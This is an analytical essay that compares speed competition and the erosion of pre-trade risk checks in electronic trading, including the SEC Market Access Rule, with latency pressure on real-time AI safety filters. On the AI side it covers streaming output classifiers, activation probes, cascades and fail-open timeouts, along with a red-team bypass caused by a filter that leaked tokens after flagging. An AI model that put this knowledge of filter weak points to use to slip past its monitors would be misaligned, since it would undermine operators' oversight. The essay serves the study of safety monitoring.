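# Speed competition and real-time safety checks: the trading record and what it predicts for AI filters

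## How orders and model outputs are checked before release

Firms that trade on electronic exchanges compete over microseconds (millionths of a second), and automated pre-trade risk checks take time to run. These checks can reject an order before it reaches the exchange, for instance because it is far too large. By 2009 some firms were sending orders without any such check, partly to save time. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) banned the practice in November 2010 with Rule 15c3-5, usually called the Market Access Rule.

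Companies that offer large language models also run checks while a user waits. An inference-time filter screens what the user types or what the model writes, and can block the reply or cut it off partway. Delay matters to these companies as it does to trading firms, so trading offers them a precedent, with rules, penalties and market data to examine.

In both settings, latency is the delay a system adds between a request and its result. For a trading firm, the request is an order and the result is the exchange's acknowledgement.

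### From the trading firm to the exchange

A trading firm's program reads market data and generates an order, say to buy 300 shares at $20. The order normally goes to a broker, an exchange member under whose identity the firm trades. In securities markets the broker is a broker-dealer, and in futures markets it is a futures commission merchant. The broker's systems forward the order to the exchange, where a computer called the matching engine pairs it with an offer to sell. A clearinghouse then settles the trade and collects collateral from the brokers on both sides.

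Checks can sit at any of these stages, and the Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) makes the case for having them at every one. Most of them compare an order, or a firm's running total, with a preset limit:

- A size limit rejects an order for more than a set number of shares or contracts.
- A price band rejects an order priced too far from the current market. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), the text that adopted the Market Access Rule, gives the example of a trader who wants 2,000 shares at $2 and enters 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a cap on size or value would let the mistake through.
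- A position limit caps how much a firm can hold at any point in the day.
- A credit limit caps the total exposure a broker will accept from one customer.
- A duplicate check looks for the same order arriving again and again, a common sign of a malfunctioning program.
- A message-rate limit caps how many orders a firm can send in a given period.

FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), the futures industry's own list, includes the size, position and price checks and adds "cancel-on-disconnect", which withdraws a firm's waiting orders if its connection drops. FindKnowDo's *Chicago Fed Letter*, a summary of the 2012 letter, lists two blunter tools alongside the message-rate limit: a cap on the money a firm can lose and a "kill switch" that halts all its trading.

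A trading firm can build size and price limits into its algorithm, and some exchanges apply their own. Credit is harder to check at an exchange, which has data only on the orders entered there. The SEC gives the example of a broker that allows a customer $1 million of credit across five exchanges. The broker can set a $200,000 limit at each one, but it cannot then shift unused credit from a quiet exchange to a busy one. A check in the broker's own systems avoids that problem, but every order must then pass through those systems.

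Post-trade checks review orders or trades after they reach the exchange. Some clearinghouses send brokers near real-time reports of their customers' trades, and some exchanges cancel trades that are clearly erroneous. The protection these checks give depends on how fast someone reacts. The SEC gives the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the broker takes two minutes to notice, the algorithm will have entered 120,000 orders worth $720 million, which a pre-trade check could have blocked.

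A customer that wants fewer checks on its orders is asking others to bear part of the risk, because losses from a bad order can spread beyond the firm that sent it. The Chicago Fed's *Controlling Risk in a Lightning-Speed Trading Environment* (2010) explains that a broker is financially responsible for its customers' trades, so it must cover a loss that a customer cannot. If the broker fails as well, the clearinghouse can draw on a pool funded by all its members, and some clearinghouses can demand more from the members once the pool runs out. The broker is also legally responsible. *Market Access*, guidance from FINRA, the body that oversees US broker-dealers, puts the compliance burden on the broker whose identifier the customer uses.

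### Sponsored and naked access

Under sponsored access, a customer sends orders straight to the exchange under the broker's identity, bypassing the broker's own systems. The customer uses its own trading platform or rents one from a vendor. The exchange or a vendor can still run pre-trade checks. Naked, or unfiltered, access is sponsored access in which the broker applies no pre-trade checks.

The Chicago Fed reports that futures traders called unfiltered access "direct market access", whereas the SEC uses that phrase for orders that do pass through the broker's systems. Under naked access, the broker had no means of its own to stop a bad order in time, though the customer could have limits in its own software. The SEC understood that some brokers simply relied on customers' assurances that they had such limits.

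The SEC cites a press report, based on research by the consultancy Aite Group, that naked access made up 38 percent of average daily volume in US stocks. Lime Brokerage gave a range of 10 to 38 percent in a letter to the SEC. The true figure is uncertain, but even 10 percent is a large amount of trading.

In March 2010, when naked access was still legal, the Chicago Fed said customers wanted it because pre-trade checks slowed their orders down. Delay can lose a trader money. A firm that sends an order to buy or sell at the going price runs the risk that the market will move before it hears whether the order went through. A firm that posts standing prices risks trading at an outdated one. If it offers shares at $20.00 and the market rises to $20.05, anyone faster can buy at the old price until the firm withdraws the offer. In both cases, the firm is trying to reach the matching engine before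 its rivals do.

Distance was the other large source of delay. The Chicago Fed cites an estimate that every 100 miles between a firm's server and the matching engine adds about a millisecond (a thousandth of a second). Exchanges responded by selling co-location, space for trading firms' servers next to their own. A check that took a small fraction of a millisecond would hardly have mattered to a firm 500 miles away, but it could be a noticeable part of a co-located firm's remaining delay.

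Besides speed, the SEC lists several attractions of these arrangements: confidentiality for trading strategies, lower operating costs and commissions, and cheaper exchange fees for customers who pooled their volume under one broker. Speed bears most directly on the checks, because a customer could get most of the other benefits from sponsored access with the checks left in. One commenter told the SEC that routing orders through a broker's risk systems would make some small firms' algorithms ineffective and their businesses unviable. The commenter opposed the rule and may have overstated the harm, but the SEC accepted that the rule would remove a speed advantage and might make some algorithms less effective. Brokers also had an incentive to weaken checks in their own systems. The futures broker MF Global removed trade limits to gain speed before a $141.5 million loss in 2008.

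### From the prompt to the reader

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Time to first token is the delay between sending a prompt and seeing the reply begin. Chat products commonly stream the reply, displaying the text as the model produces it. At 50 tokens a second, a 500-token reply takes ten seconds to write, and streaming lets the user start reading almost immediately instead of waiting the full ten seconds.

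Typically, an input classifier, often a smaller language model, checks the prompt first and determines whether to forward it to the main model. This catches openly harmful requests, but only a check on the output can catch harm that first appears in the answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a harmless question about pesticide toxicity whose answer turns into a synthesis route after several paragraphs.

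Streaming makes it harder to check a model's output before the user sees it. An operator can classify the reply once it is complete, but by then the user may have read it. Holding back the whole reply until the classifier has finished prevents this but loses the benefit of streaming. The remaining option is to score the reply as the model generates it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used this approach at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and required the design to preserve both streaming and time to first token. Their output classifier estimates at every token, from the text so far, whether the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system stops the stream.

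An unfinished reply is hard to judge. "To synthesise this compound, you would first need" could begin a refusal, a textbook overview or a working recipe. A filter that stops replies early will interrupt legitimate answers, and one that waits for more evidence may let the recipe out. Lenin and colleagues address this with a filter that stops the reply if one token scores at least 0.975 on a scale from 0 to 1, or if two consecutive tokens each score at least 0.70. The higher threshold allows the filter to catch very short harmful answers, and the lower one catches replies that become harmful gradually.

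A system can also detect a harmful reply but fail to stop it immediately. When Anthropic invited outsiders to attack an early version of its classifiers, one participant appeared to have found a general way around them. Sharma and colleagues traced this to an implementation error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply.

A filter can check the main model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes each token, instead of reading text. A probe is a small classifier that looks for signs of harm in these activations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out that probes need little extra computation because the main model has already done most of it. Google uses such probes in public versions of Gemini. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*,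 Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe the trade-off between probes and a second language model that reads the text. The second model can be precise and can inspect held-back text before delivery, but calling it often adds cost and delay.

Operators can combine probes and language models in a cascade. In the version that Kramár and colleagues tested, the system passes prompts with low probe scores, flags those with high scores, and sends only the uncertain cases to a full language model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade at Anthropic in which a probe screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which reads the reply together with its prompt. The second stage is slower and takes more compute, but most users never encounter it.

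The timing of the verdict matters as much as the type of classifier. A blocking filter must return its verdict before the user sees the text. It can still work with streaming if it checks the reply in pieces. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026) describes a synchronous mode that holds back one or more chunks, checks them and then sends them on. A parallel filter runs while the text is already on the user's screen, so it can only stop or withdraw the text afterwards. Microsoft announced an option of this kind for its Azure OpenAI service that returns text immediately instead of buffering it, and presented this as a significant reduction in latency.

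### The critical path

The critical path is the set of steps that must finish before a system can release a result. A check adds latency only if it is on this path.

Suppose an input check takes 100 milliseconds and the model needs 400 to produce its first token. If the model waits for the check, the user waits 500 milliseconds. If both start together and the system holds the reply until the check passes, the user waits 400, and the check adds no delay unless it takes longer than the model. However, OpenAI warns developers who run input checks alongside the model that it may already have used tokens or called external tools by the time a check flags the input. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends running the check first when starting the model would be too costly or risky, and in parallel when lower latency matters more.

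*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library that makes the same choice explicit for probes. The library can run a probe "inline", on the path that generates the text, where it can stop the reply. This adds a delay of roughly m × (c + p) at each step, where m is the number of readings the probe takes, c the time to copy out the activations for one reading and p the time to score them. On a server that batches many users' requests, a slow probe can hold up the whole batch. The library can also run the probe asynchronously, off the path, where it observes without delaying the reply. If an asynchronous probe falls behind, the library by default discards the oldest readings and lets the model carry on.

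An inline check can also have a time limit, and the operator must choose what happens when the check exceeds it. The system can either stop the reply (failing closed) or let it continue unchecked (failing open). A filter that fails open can therefore be on the critical path without checking every reply.

In trading, an order has to pass the broker's pre-trade check before it reaches the market, while post-trade monitoring doesn't hold it up. With sponsored access, orders bypass the broker's systems, and with naked access they also skip the broker's check. Post-trade monitoring has the same weakness as an AI filter that runs in parallel with the model's output, because anything released before the check reacts has already reached the market or the reader.

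Firms that want less delay can make a check faster, loosen it, move it off the critical path or remove it. The evidence needs to show which of these they choose when a check slows a product that competes on speed, and in particular whether they keep the check.

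## Why a race for speed puts pressure on safety checks

A firm deciding whether to keep a pre-trade check has to weigh the profit it gives up because the check slows its orders against the loss it avoids when the check stops a bad one. Economists have modelled the forgone profit and measured it on a real exchange, but the avoided loss is much harder to estimate because runaway algorithms are rare.

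### The race for a stale price

Fast firms race for outdated offers, such as shares still on sale at $20.00 after the market has risen to $20.05. The trigger is often public, such as a jump in the price of a closely related futures contract, so every fast firm sees it at almost the same moment. Rivals send orders to buy, and the firm that made the offer sends a message to cancel it. The exchange processes these messages one at a time in order of arrival, so only the first to arrive succeeds.

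Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, modelled this race, which traders call sniping or latency arbitrage. In the model, N equally fast firms each win one race in N on average, and a firm slower than the rest wins essentially none. Firms that post prices expect to lose some of these races, so they recover the money through the spread, the gap between the prices at which they buy and sell. The spread settles where

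rate of investor trades × half the spread = (rate of public jumps + rate of private jumps) × average loss per jump

The left side of the equation is what these firms earn from ordinary investors, and the right side is what they lose when the price jumps, either on public news or on information that only one trader has. The equation doesn't include speed. If every firm halves its reaction time, one of them still wins the race after each piece of public news, and the prize is as large as before. The pressure on a slow check therefore doesn't ease as the market gets faster.

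Taken literally, the model implies that a check adding one microsecond of delay costs a firm as much as a check adding a thousand. Real races are partly random, so the actual cost depends on how narrowly firms win.

### What real races are worth

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, measured those margins using every message that trading firms exchanged with the London Stock Exchange about the 350 largest UK stocks over 43 trading days in 2015. Ordinary market data omit failed orders and cancellations, so they don't show who lost each race. The researchers counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same stock at the same price, and some succeeded while others failed, within a window too short for the second to be reacting to the first. The window averaged about 200 microseconds and never exceeded 500.

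The average stock in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The whole sample had 71,493 races a day. The researchers measured a race's length, which is also the winning margin, as the time from the first successful message to the first failed one. The median was 46 microseconds, the mean was 79, and the most common result was between 5 and 10 microseconds. In about 4 percent of races, the loser's message reached the exchange slightly before the winner's, but small random delays inside the exchange reversed their order.

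The average race was worth only £1.85, judged by the market price ten seconds later, but the races added up to £132,378 over a day. Aquilina and colleagues extrapolate this to about £60 million a year for the UK and $5 billion for stock markets worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how they define a race. Six firms won about 82 percent of the races. A small disadvantage matters to these firms, even though no single race matters much, because it is repeated thousands of times a day.

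### The price of a slow check

Take a firm that wins 20 percent of these races, about the same as the leading firm in the London data. It wins some 14,300 races a day, worth about £26,500. Now suppose it adds a check that delays its orders by c microseconds while its rivals change nothing. It loses every race that it would have won by less than c. The published distribution of margins then gives the cost:

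| Delay from the check (microseconds) | Share of wins lost | Races lost per day | Profit lost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | 10% | 1,430 | £2,650 |
| 12.7 | 25% | 3,575 | £6,620 |
| 45.6 | 50% | 7,150 | £13,240 |
| 120.9 | 75% | 10,725 | £19,860 |
| 201.9 | 90% | 12,870 | £23,830 |

This rough estimate assumes that the firm's margins match the average and that close races are worth as much as the others. But races with two participants inside 50 microseconds averaged £1.58, so the table somewhat overstates the cost of a short delay. The table also assumes that every message is delayed, whereas a check on new orders need not slow cancellations, which win about a tenth of races. However, the data cover only stocks on one exchange, and a firm that races on many exchanges would lose more.

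Estimating the expected loss from an unchecked failure requires assumptions, because the race data contain no runaway algorithms. The SEC's $720 million example doesn't help, since that was the value of the orders sent, not the money lost. Suppose an unchecked failure would cost £100 million, the same order of magnitude as MF Global's loss in 2008, and has a 4 percent chance of occurring in any year. The expected loss is then £4 million a year, or £16,000 for each of 250 trading days.

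If the firm bears the whole loss, a check that takes 12.7 microseconds is worth paying for, because it costs £6,620 a day and prevents £16,000 a day in expected losses. But if the firm can lose only £30 million before it fails, its own expected loss drops to £4,800 a day, and removing the check adds £1,820 a day to its expected profit. The danger is the same, but others would bear £70 million of the potential damage.

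The broker is next in line to bear the losses, so it might insist on the check. If it can cover £40 million, it and the customer together face expected losses of £11,200 a day, which is more than the check costs, so they should agree to keep it. If a small broker can cover only £10 million, their combined expected losses are £6,400 a day, slightly less than the check costs. The clearinghouse and its other members absorb the rest. A fast customer therefore has a reason to look for a broker that has little capital or underestimates the risk. Other traders who suffer from the disorderly prices have no say in the decision.

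How much of the loss a firm bears also affects which checks it would keep. A firm that bears the full £100 million would tolerate a delay of up to about 77 microseconds, while one that bears £30 million would tolerate up to about 9 microseconds. Both delays are interpolated between the published percentiles.

Once one firm drops its safety check, competition pushes the others to do the same. Suppose five such firms share the races equally, each with £30 million at stake and each running the 12.7-microsecond check. If one firm drops the check, and it comes a close second about as often as it narrowly wins, it gains roughly £6,600 a day from its rivals. They can win those races back by dropping their checks too. Once all five have done so, each again wins a fifth of the races but now carries £4,800 a day in expected losses. Outsiders carry another £56,000 a day. All five firms would be better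 off if they had all kept the check, but no firm gains by being the only one to keep it.

### Three ways out

The comparison reduces to one line. Let G be the daily race profit that a firm loses to the delay, p the daily chance of a failure that the check would stop, L the total loss from such a failure, and b the share of that loss that the firm bears. The firm keeps the check if

b × p × L > G

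The pressure to erode the check should disappear if G is zero, and there are two ways to make it zero. Raising b to 1 is another, less reliable remedy.

A post-trade check is off the critical path, so G is zero and the firm has no speed-related reason to drop it. But a firm under pressure might move other checks off the critical path, where they protect less, and could still report that it has them.

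A safety check that delays every rival equally doesn't change who wins a race, because only relative speed matters. The London exchange works this way in part. Its gateways run risk checks on each message after it has crossed what Aquilina and colleagues call the finish line, the point where the message leaves the trading firm's control. A firm can't gain an edge by avoiding those checks. A rule that requires each broker to run its own check is weaker, because brokers can still compete over whose check is fastest, and the fastest check may be the least thorough.

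Changing how exchanges match orders has a similar effect. Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders, match them in batches, for instance every tenth of a second, and let price instead of arrival time decide who trades. A check that takes 50 microseconds would then make a firm miss the batch only if the news broke in the last 50 microseconds of the interval, about one time in 2,000. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013) argued in a letter to the US futures regulator that batching would remove the incentive to sacrifice robust code for speed.

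When b equals 1, the firm bears the full loss and can't profit by pushing risk onto its broker or the clearinghouse, but it may still drop a slow check. In the example, a check that takes 121 microseconds costs the firm £19,860 a day in lost races and saves it £16,000, so a firm with unlimited funds would remove it. Removing it makes the market as a whole worse off, because the £19,860 would otherwise go to another firm, while the £16,000 is real damage. Full liability gives the firm reason to keep the check only when the expected loss exceeds the prize, and a firm can't be fully liable for more than it owns.

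### Models of the race to build AI

AI researchers have their own models of competitors that give up safety for speed. These models cover the speed of development, over months or years, rather than the milliseconds a finished AI system takes to reply.

The best known is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it, each of n developers chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which determines how likely it is to avoid disaster if it wins. More safety means slower development, and the fastest developer wins. Averaged over the developers' possible abilities, each one's expected payoff is

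(1/n) × S + ((n − 1)/n) × (1 − e) × S

Here S is the expected safety of the winner, and e measures how much a developer minds losing. A developer receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 in a disaster. If e is 0, it doesn't matter who wins, and cutting safety gains nothing. If e is 1, only the winner gets anything, as in a trading race. Every developer wants S to be high, but when e is above 0, each also prefers to win, and it can improve its odds of winning by lowering its own safety.

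*To regulate or not* (2019) models the race as a series of rounds. Safe developers give up some of their payoff in each round and move at speed 1, while unsafe ones give up none and move faster. At a speed of 1.25, for example, an unsafe developer would finish a 100-step race in 80 rounds.

In the Armstrong model, everyone chooses once, so nobody can react to a rival. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms can watch each other and decide when to stop. If the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rivals do, but when firms can't observe each other well, the outcome is a war of attrition. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium, and two evenly matched firms can't sustain a lasting joint slowdown. These results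 suggest that trading firms would struggle to slow down together, because the failures that checks guard against are rare and firms can't easily see which checks their rivals run.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes two forces that also appear in the trading example: labs compete for a commercial prize, and each lab counts only its own share of the catastrophe risk its speed creates. In an illustrative calibration, three racing labs pass through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. These figures aren't a forecast, because they depend on assumptions that include a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed.

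Removing the contest first closes more than 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, or 69 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent. The contest explains less of the gap if the other force is removed first. Averaged over both orders, it accounts for 65 percent of the gap in the first case and 44 percent in the second. For trading, this suggests that imposing the same delay on all rivals could reduce risk at least as much as making each firm pay for its own failures, though the balance would depend on the size of the prize.

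Gan also finds that restraint by one lab achieves much less than a rule for all labs, because the lab's rivals slow down only partly. In this model, safety audits don't slow the race if they leave the gain from speed intact. Similarly, a rule that requires each broker to run some check still leaves brokers competing over how fast the check is.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe choices depended not just on participants' appetite for risk but also on early momentum, the opponent's behavior and fear of falling behind. If traders behave similarly, a firm might drop a check because a rival seems faster, without doing the arithmetic above. However, a simplified game between two people is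 weak evidence about a company with a risk department.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the premise that racing is the best choice whatever the other side does. It argues that advocates overestimate the gains, that racing increases several risks, and that it makes opponents more likely to race. The objection is stronger for AI filters than for trading, because trading firms make measurable gains from speed every day, while it isn't obvious how much an AI company gains by replying slightly sooner.

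Companies that run AI filters share an incentive with the competitors in both kinds of race, because they gain from being faster and don't bear all the harm. But they mostly don't compete for a winner-takes-all prize. A trading firm that arrives 46 microseconds behind its rival gets nothing, while a company whose chatbot replies 100 milliseconds late loses only the customers who would switch because of the delay, so a slow filter should reduce its business gradually. In Gan's model, a catastrophe destroys every lab's stake, including that of the lab that caused it. A single dangerous chatbot reply, however, may injure a stranger and do the company little harm, which would make b small. Companies that run AI filters could therefore face both less competitive pressure to be fast and less restraint from liability, and theory alone can't determine which matters more.

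### What the argument predicts

If competition for speed is what erodes checks, the trading record should show several patterns:

- Firms should cut the checks that delay orders and leave post-trade monitoring alone. If they neglected both equally, cost or carelessness would be a better explanation than speed.
- The pressure should be strongest among the few firms that win or lose by microseconds. A firm that always arrives a millisecond late has nothing to gain from a thinner check.
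- Checks should be weakest where customers and brokers have little capital relative to the damage they could cause.
- After a rule requires every broker to run checks, firms should stop removing them and start competing to make them faster. Some of that will be better engineering, and some may be thinner checks. Checks that the exchange runs for everyone should not erode in this way.
- Serious failures should often involve a check that someone removed or loosened to save time. If the missing check would have added no meaningful delay, the race doesn't explain the failure.

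The ban on naked access offers a partial test, because it slowed the firms that had used such access and left others alone.

If this argument is right, AI companies would keep fast filters on the critical path. They would move slow ones off it, run them only on suspicious cases or give them a time limit. They would remove filters entirely less often than trading firms remove checks, because a short delay doesn't lose them everything to a faster rival. They would also be more willing to hold text back when they expect to bear the consequences of a harmful reply themselves. If a company drops a filter that adds no delay, it must have a reason other than latency.

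## What regulators required of trading firms

A trading firm that drops its pre-trade checks gains a speed advantage over rivals that keep theirs, and a rule that binds every firm can remove that advantage. The Market Access Rule did this in US securities markets by requiring every broker with access to an exchange to check orders before they reach it. However, it let each broker set its own limits and run its own software.

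Exchanges and industry bodies already had rules and guidance on the subject, but much of the guidance was only advisory. In January 2010 the SEC approved a Nasdaq rule requiring controls on sponsored access, but the rule applied only to trading on Nasdaq. In a proposal the same month, the SEC argued for one standard across all markets, partly so that firms couldn't exploit differences between the exchanges' rules.

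The SEC received 47 comment letters, nearly all supporting the rule's aim, and adopted the rule with few changes on November 3, 2010. Brokers had to comply from July 14, 2011. The SEC later gave them until November 30, 2011 to set credit and capital limits, and to meet the rule's requirements for bonds and other fixed-income securities.

### What brokers must check

The rule covers stocks, options, exchange-traded funds and debt securities. The SEC estimated that it would apply to 1,375 brokers, which need the following controls:

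| Control | Example | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Credit and capital limits | Reject an order that would take a customer over its credit limit, or the broker's own traders over their capital limit | Before the order reaches the exchange |
| Erroneous orders | Reject an order whose price or size is out of bounds, or that looks like a duplicate | Before the order reaches the exchange |
| Trading rules | Reject an order in a stock whose trading the exchange has halted | Before the order reaches the exchange |
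| Restricted securities | Reject an options order from a firm that isn't qualified to trade options | Before the order reaches the exchange |
| System access | Admit only people and accounts that the broker has approved | When someone tries to use the system |
| Execution reports | Send surveillance staff an immediate report of each trade | After the trade |

The credit limit applies to a customer's total exposure across all markets. The SEC expects the broker to base it on the customer's business, finances and trading patterns, to document the decision and to keep the limit up to date. Where appropriate, the broker must also set narrower limits, for instance by industry or security. One commenter worried that the SEC might later penalize a broker for not tuning its limits finely enough. The SEC kept the requirement and left the judgment to brokers.

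A broker can check orders for errors one at a time or over a short period. Checking over a period matters for runaway algorithms, because each of their orders may look normal by itself. In the SEC's example, the faulty orders are for only 300 shares each, so a limit on order size would not stop them, and the broker would need a duplicate check or a limit on the running total.

Most of the controls in the table are on the critical path, but the execution reports aren't. The SEC also said that staff don't have to look for fraud or manipulation as soon as a report arrives. The rule therefore slows trading only through the checks that can reject an order.

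### Why checks after the trade were not enough

The SEC's proposal gave the example of a faulty algorithm that enters 120,000 orders worth $720 million in two minutes. That is $6 million a second, so even a monitor that raised the alarm after one second would have let through $6 million in orders, and someone would still have to stop the algorithm. The example is hypothetical, but it shows why people would respond too slowly.

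The proposal also described a case in which alerts failed to stop a broker's trading. Southwest Securities, a US broker, announced a $6.3 million quarterly loss in September 2009 after another broker that traded through it far exceeded its credit limits. The exchange sent Southwest alerts during the day, but the firm didn't respond in time and the trading continued until the close.

Other incidents in the proposal involved plain errors. In December 2005, a trader at Mizuho Securities in Japan meant to sell one share for 610,000 yen but offered 610,000 shares at one yen each. In September 2008, a flood of erroneous orders from one firm cut Google's share price by as much as 93 percent, and Nasdaq had to cancel many trades. Erroneous trades also pushed shares of Rambus, a technology company, down about 35 percent in January 2010. These cases support the argument for automatic checks, but they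 are weak evidence that a race for speed had weakened such checks, because the SEC didn't trace any of them to a check removed to save time.

On May 6, 2010, between the proposal and the final rule, US markets fell more than 5 percent within minutes and then recovered. The SEC used the episode to illustrate how fast an error could spread, but didn't present it as a failure of market access controls.

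Some commenters wanted a lighter credit check. One proposed measuring exposure from completed trades, either during the day or after the close, so that a broker would block new orders only once a customer had exceeded its limit. The SEC refused because a fast algorithm can build up a large exposure before the broker has counted its trades. The check must count orders as the customer enters them and reject any that would exceed the limit. The proposal would have let firms move the credit check off the critical path and still comply.

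### Which orders the rule covers

Some commenters wanted the rule to cover only naked access, the practice that had prompted it. They argued that a broker's trading for itself, or its ordinary business for customers, was less dangerous and that new checks would duplicate existing ones. The SEC replied that a broker can breach a limit or send a faulty order in any kind of trading. It also expected most brokers to have suitable checks on this business already, so the extra cost should be small.

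The rule also covered firms' own trading, so a firm could not escape the checks by registering as a broker. One commenter predicted that some algorithmic trading firms would register to avoid the delay of going through someone else's systems. Such a firm runs the checks itself and can make them as fast as its engineers can manage. It also has less reason to be strict than an outside broker worried about its own money.

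The SEC closed another gap at alternative trading systems, private venues that match orders but aren't exchanges. Under the original proposal, orders from customers who aren't brokers could have reached these venues without passing any broker's check. Nine commenters addressed the problem, and the final rule requires the venue's operator to run the checks on those orders.

Several commenters preferred to have exchanges run some of the checks, because every order on an exchange would then get the same treatment. This is close to the remedy of delaying all rivals equally. The SEC agreed that exchange checks were useful and let brokers use them, but it kept the primary responsibility with brokers. That choice made brokers answerable for each customer's total exposure across exchanges, but it also left them room to compete on the speed of their checks.

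### Who controls the checks

A broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of its checks. In practice, its staff must be able to watch the checks in real time, and only the broker can decide to change a limit. A broker can no longer accept a customer's word that the customer has its own checks.

The broker can write the software itself or buy a system from a vendor or an exchange, and the equipment can be on the vendor's premises. But the vendor must be independent of the customer, and the broker must investigate whether the system works instead of relying on the vendor's assurance. The SEC judges independence by the substance of the relationship, so a vendor with a large business interest in the customer might not qualify even if the two companies have separate owners.

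Some commenters objected to this requirement because some customers had fast, sophisticated systems of their own. One suggested that a broker could buy the customer's system and disable the customer's control over it. Another warned that the delay from an independent system "could destroy the business model" for some brokers and options traders. The SEC accepted that a customer's technology might be effective, but it didn't want customers to police themselves. Customers can add stricter checks to the broker's, but the broker can't rely on software that the customer designed or maintains.

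The SEC made an exception for customers that are registered brokers. Such a customer may know the final investor far better than the broker that connects to the exchange. The connecting broker can therefore sign a written contract assigning that customer specific regulatory controls, such as watching the investor's account for manipulation. The connecting broker must still run the credit limits and the checks for erroneous orders itself, and it remains responsible if the other broker fails to carry out the assigned controls.

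Each broker must also review its controls at least once a year, following written procedures, and fix any problems promptly. Its chief executive must then certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. Commenters called this burdensome and suggested that a risk or compliance officer, or an outside firm, certify instead. The SEC kept the chief executive responsible, though brokers can combine the certificate with the one that FINRA already requires.

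The chief executive has to certify the system every year, which makes it harder for a trading desk to loosen a check quietly and adds no delay to an order. In its cost estimates, the SEC allowed five hours a year for this certification, so the chief executive must rely heavily on information from staff.

### Where the SEC gave ground

The rule requires controls that are "reasonably designed" and sets no numerical limits for order size, price or credit. The SEC wanted to let brokers that serve small investors use different checks from those that serve high-frequency traders. Commenters welcomed the flexibility, particularly for duplicate orders, because some legitimate strategies send many similar orders and a crude filter would reject them. The SEC told brokers to consider each customer's normal trading when they set the filter.

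Flexibility also makes it harder to detect when a broker has weakened its checks. A broker that removes its size check has clearly broken the rule, but one that raises the limit from 10,000 shares to a million may be able to argue that its customer trades in large amounts. Regulators have had to settle some of these cases by imposing penalties.

Another concession lets brokers split a customer's credit limit among the exchanges. In the SEC's example, a $1 million limit is divided into five limits of $200,000. The customer's orders can then reach the exchange without passing through the broker's systems, so sponsored access remained legal after the ban on naked access.

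The SEC also allowed brokers to count unexecuted orders at less than full value. Some firms send far more orders than they expect to complete, so counting every one in full would greatly overstate what they might owe. A broker can use a model to estimate how many will execute, provided it keeps checking the model's accuracy.

Suppose a customer has a $1 million limit and 5 percent of its orders normally execute. If the broker counts outstanding orders at full value, the customer can have at most $1 million of them, but a 95 percent discount raises that to $20 million. If the customer's algorithm malfunctions and all those orders execute, the exposure is 20 times the limit. A model based on normal trading may therefore be least reliable during the kind of failure the check is meant to catch, so the broker also needs sound limits on price, size and repetition.

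Finally, the SEC tried to keep brokers from checking the same order twice. When several brokers handle an order, only the one with access to the market must apply the rule. The SEC also partly exempted brokers that forward orders between exchanges to comply with Rule 611, which stops an exchange from executing a stock order at a worse price than another exchange is displaying. Another broker has just checked those orders, so the forwarding broker needs only the controls against erroneous and duplicate orders.

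### What the SEC expected it to cost

The SEC estimated the cost to the industry at $114.4 million initially and $112.9 million a year after that, or about $83,000 and then $82,000 a year per broker. The annual figure is $65 million for technology and $47.9 million for legal and compliance work.

The initial figure depends on an illustrative assumption that only 5 percent of brokers, or 69 firms, would have to build a system from scratch. Each of these would spend about $270,000 on technology and $32,000 on compliance. The other 1,306 would each spend about $40,000 on upgrading existing systems and the same amount on compliance as the first group. If 20 percent of brokers had to start from scratch, the initial total would be about $162 million at the same costs per firm.

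Commenters thought the SEC's cost estimates were far too low. One put the cost of suitable technology at $500,000 to $1 million a year, and another at more than $2 million. The SEC answered that its figures were averages and that most brokers already complied or nearly did. Both could be right, since a broker that relied on naked access would pay much more than the average. If so, the average is a poor guide to what the rule would cost the firms whose behavior it was meant to change.

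The totals also leave out the value of lost speed. The SEC acknowledged that the rule would probably increase latency, reduce liquidity (the ease of trading without moving the price) and raise trading costs, but it didn't estimate the size of these effects. For the fastest firms, the lost speed could easily cost more than the software. In the London example, a check that took 12.7 microseconds cost a leading firm £6,620 a day, or about £1.65 million over 250 trading days. But that calculation assumes the firm's rivals run no check, and a rule that applies to every firm removes much of the loss.

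### The dispute over speed and competition

Lime Brokerage, which served high-speed traders, wanted checks imposed on everyone. Such a broker had a commercial reason to favor a general rule, because without one, customers who valued speed could leave for a broker that checked less. The SEC made a similar argument. It knew of brokers that had refused to offer naked access because of the risk, and it warned that competition could force them to start. The economic models describe this same race, but the SEC presented it as a danger and gave no example of a broker that had changed its policy under pressure.

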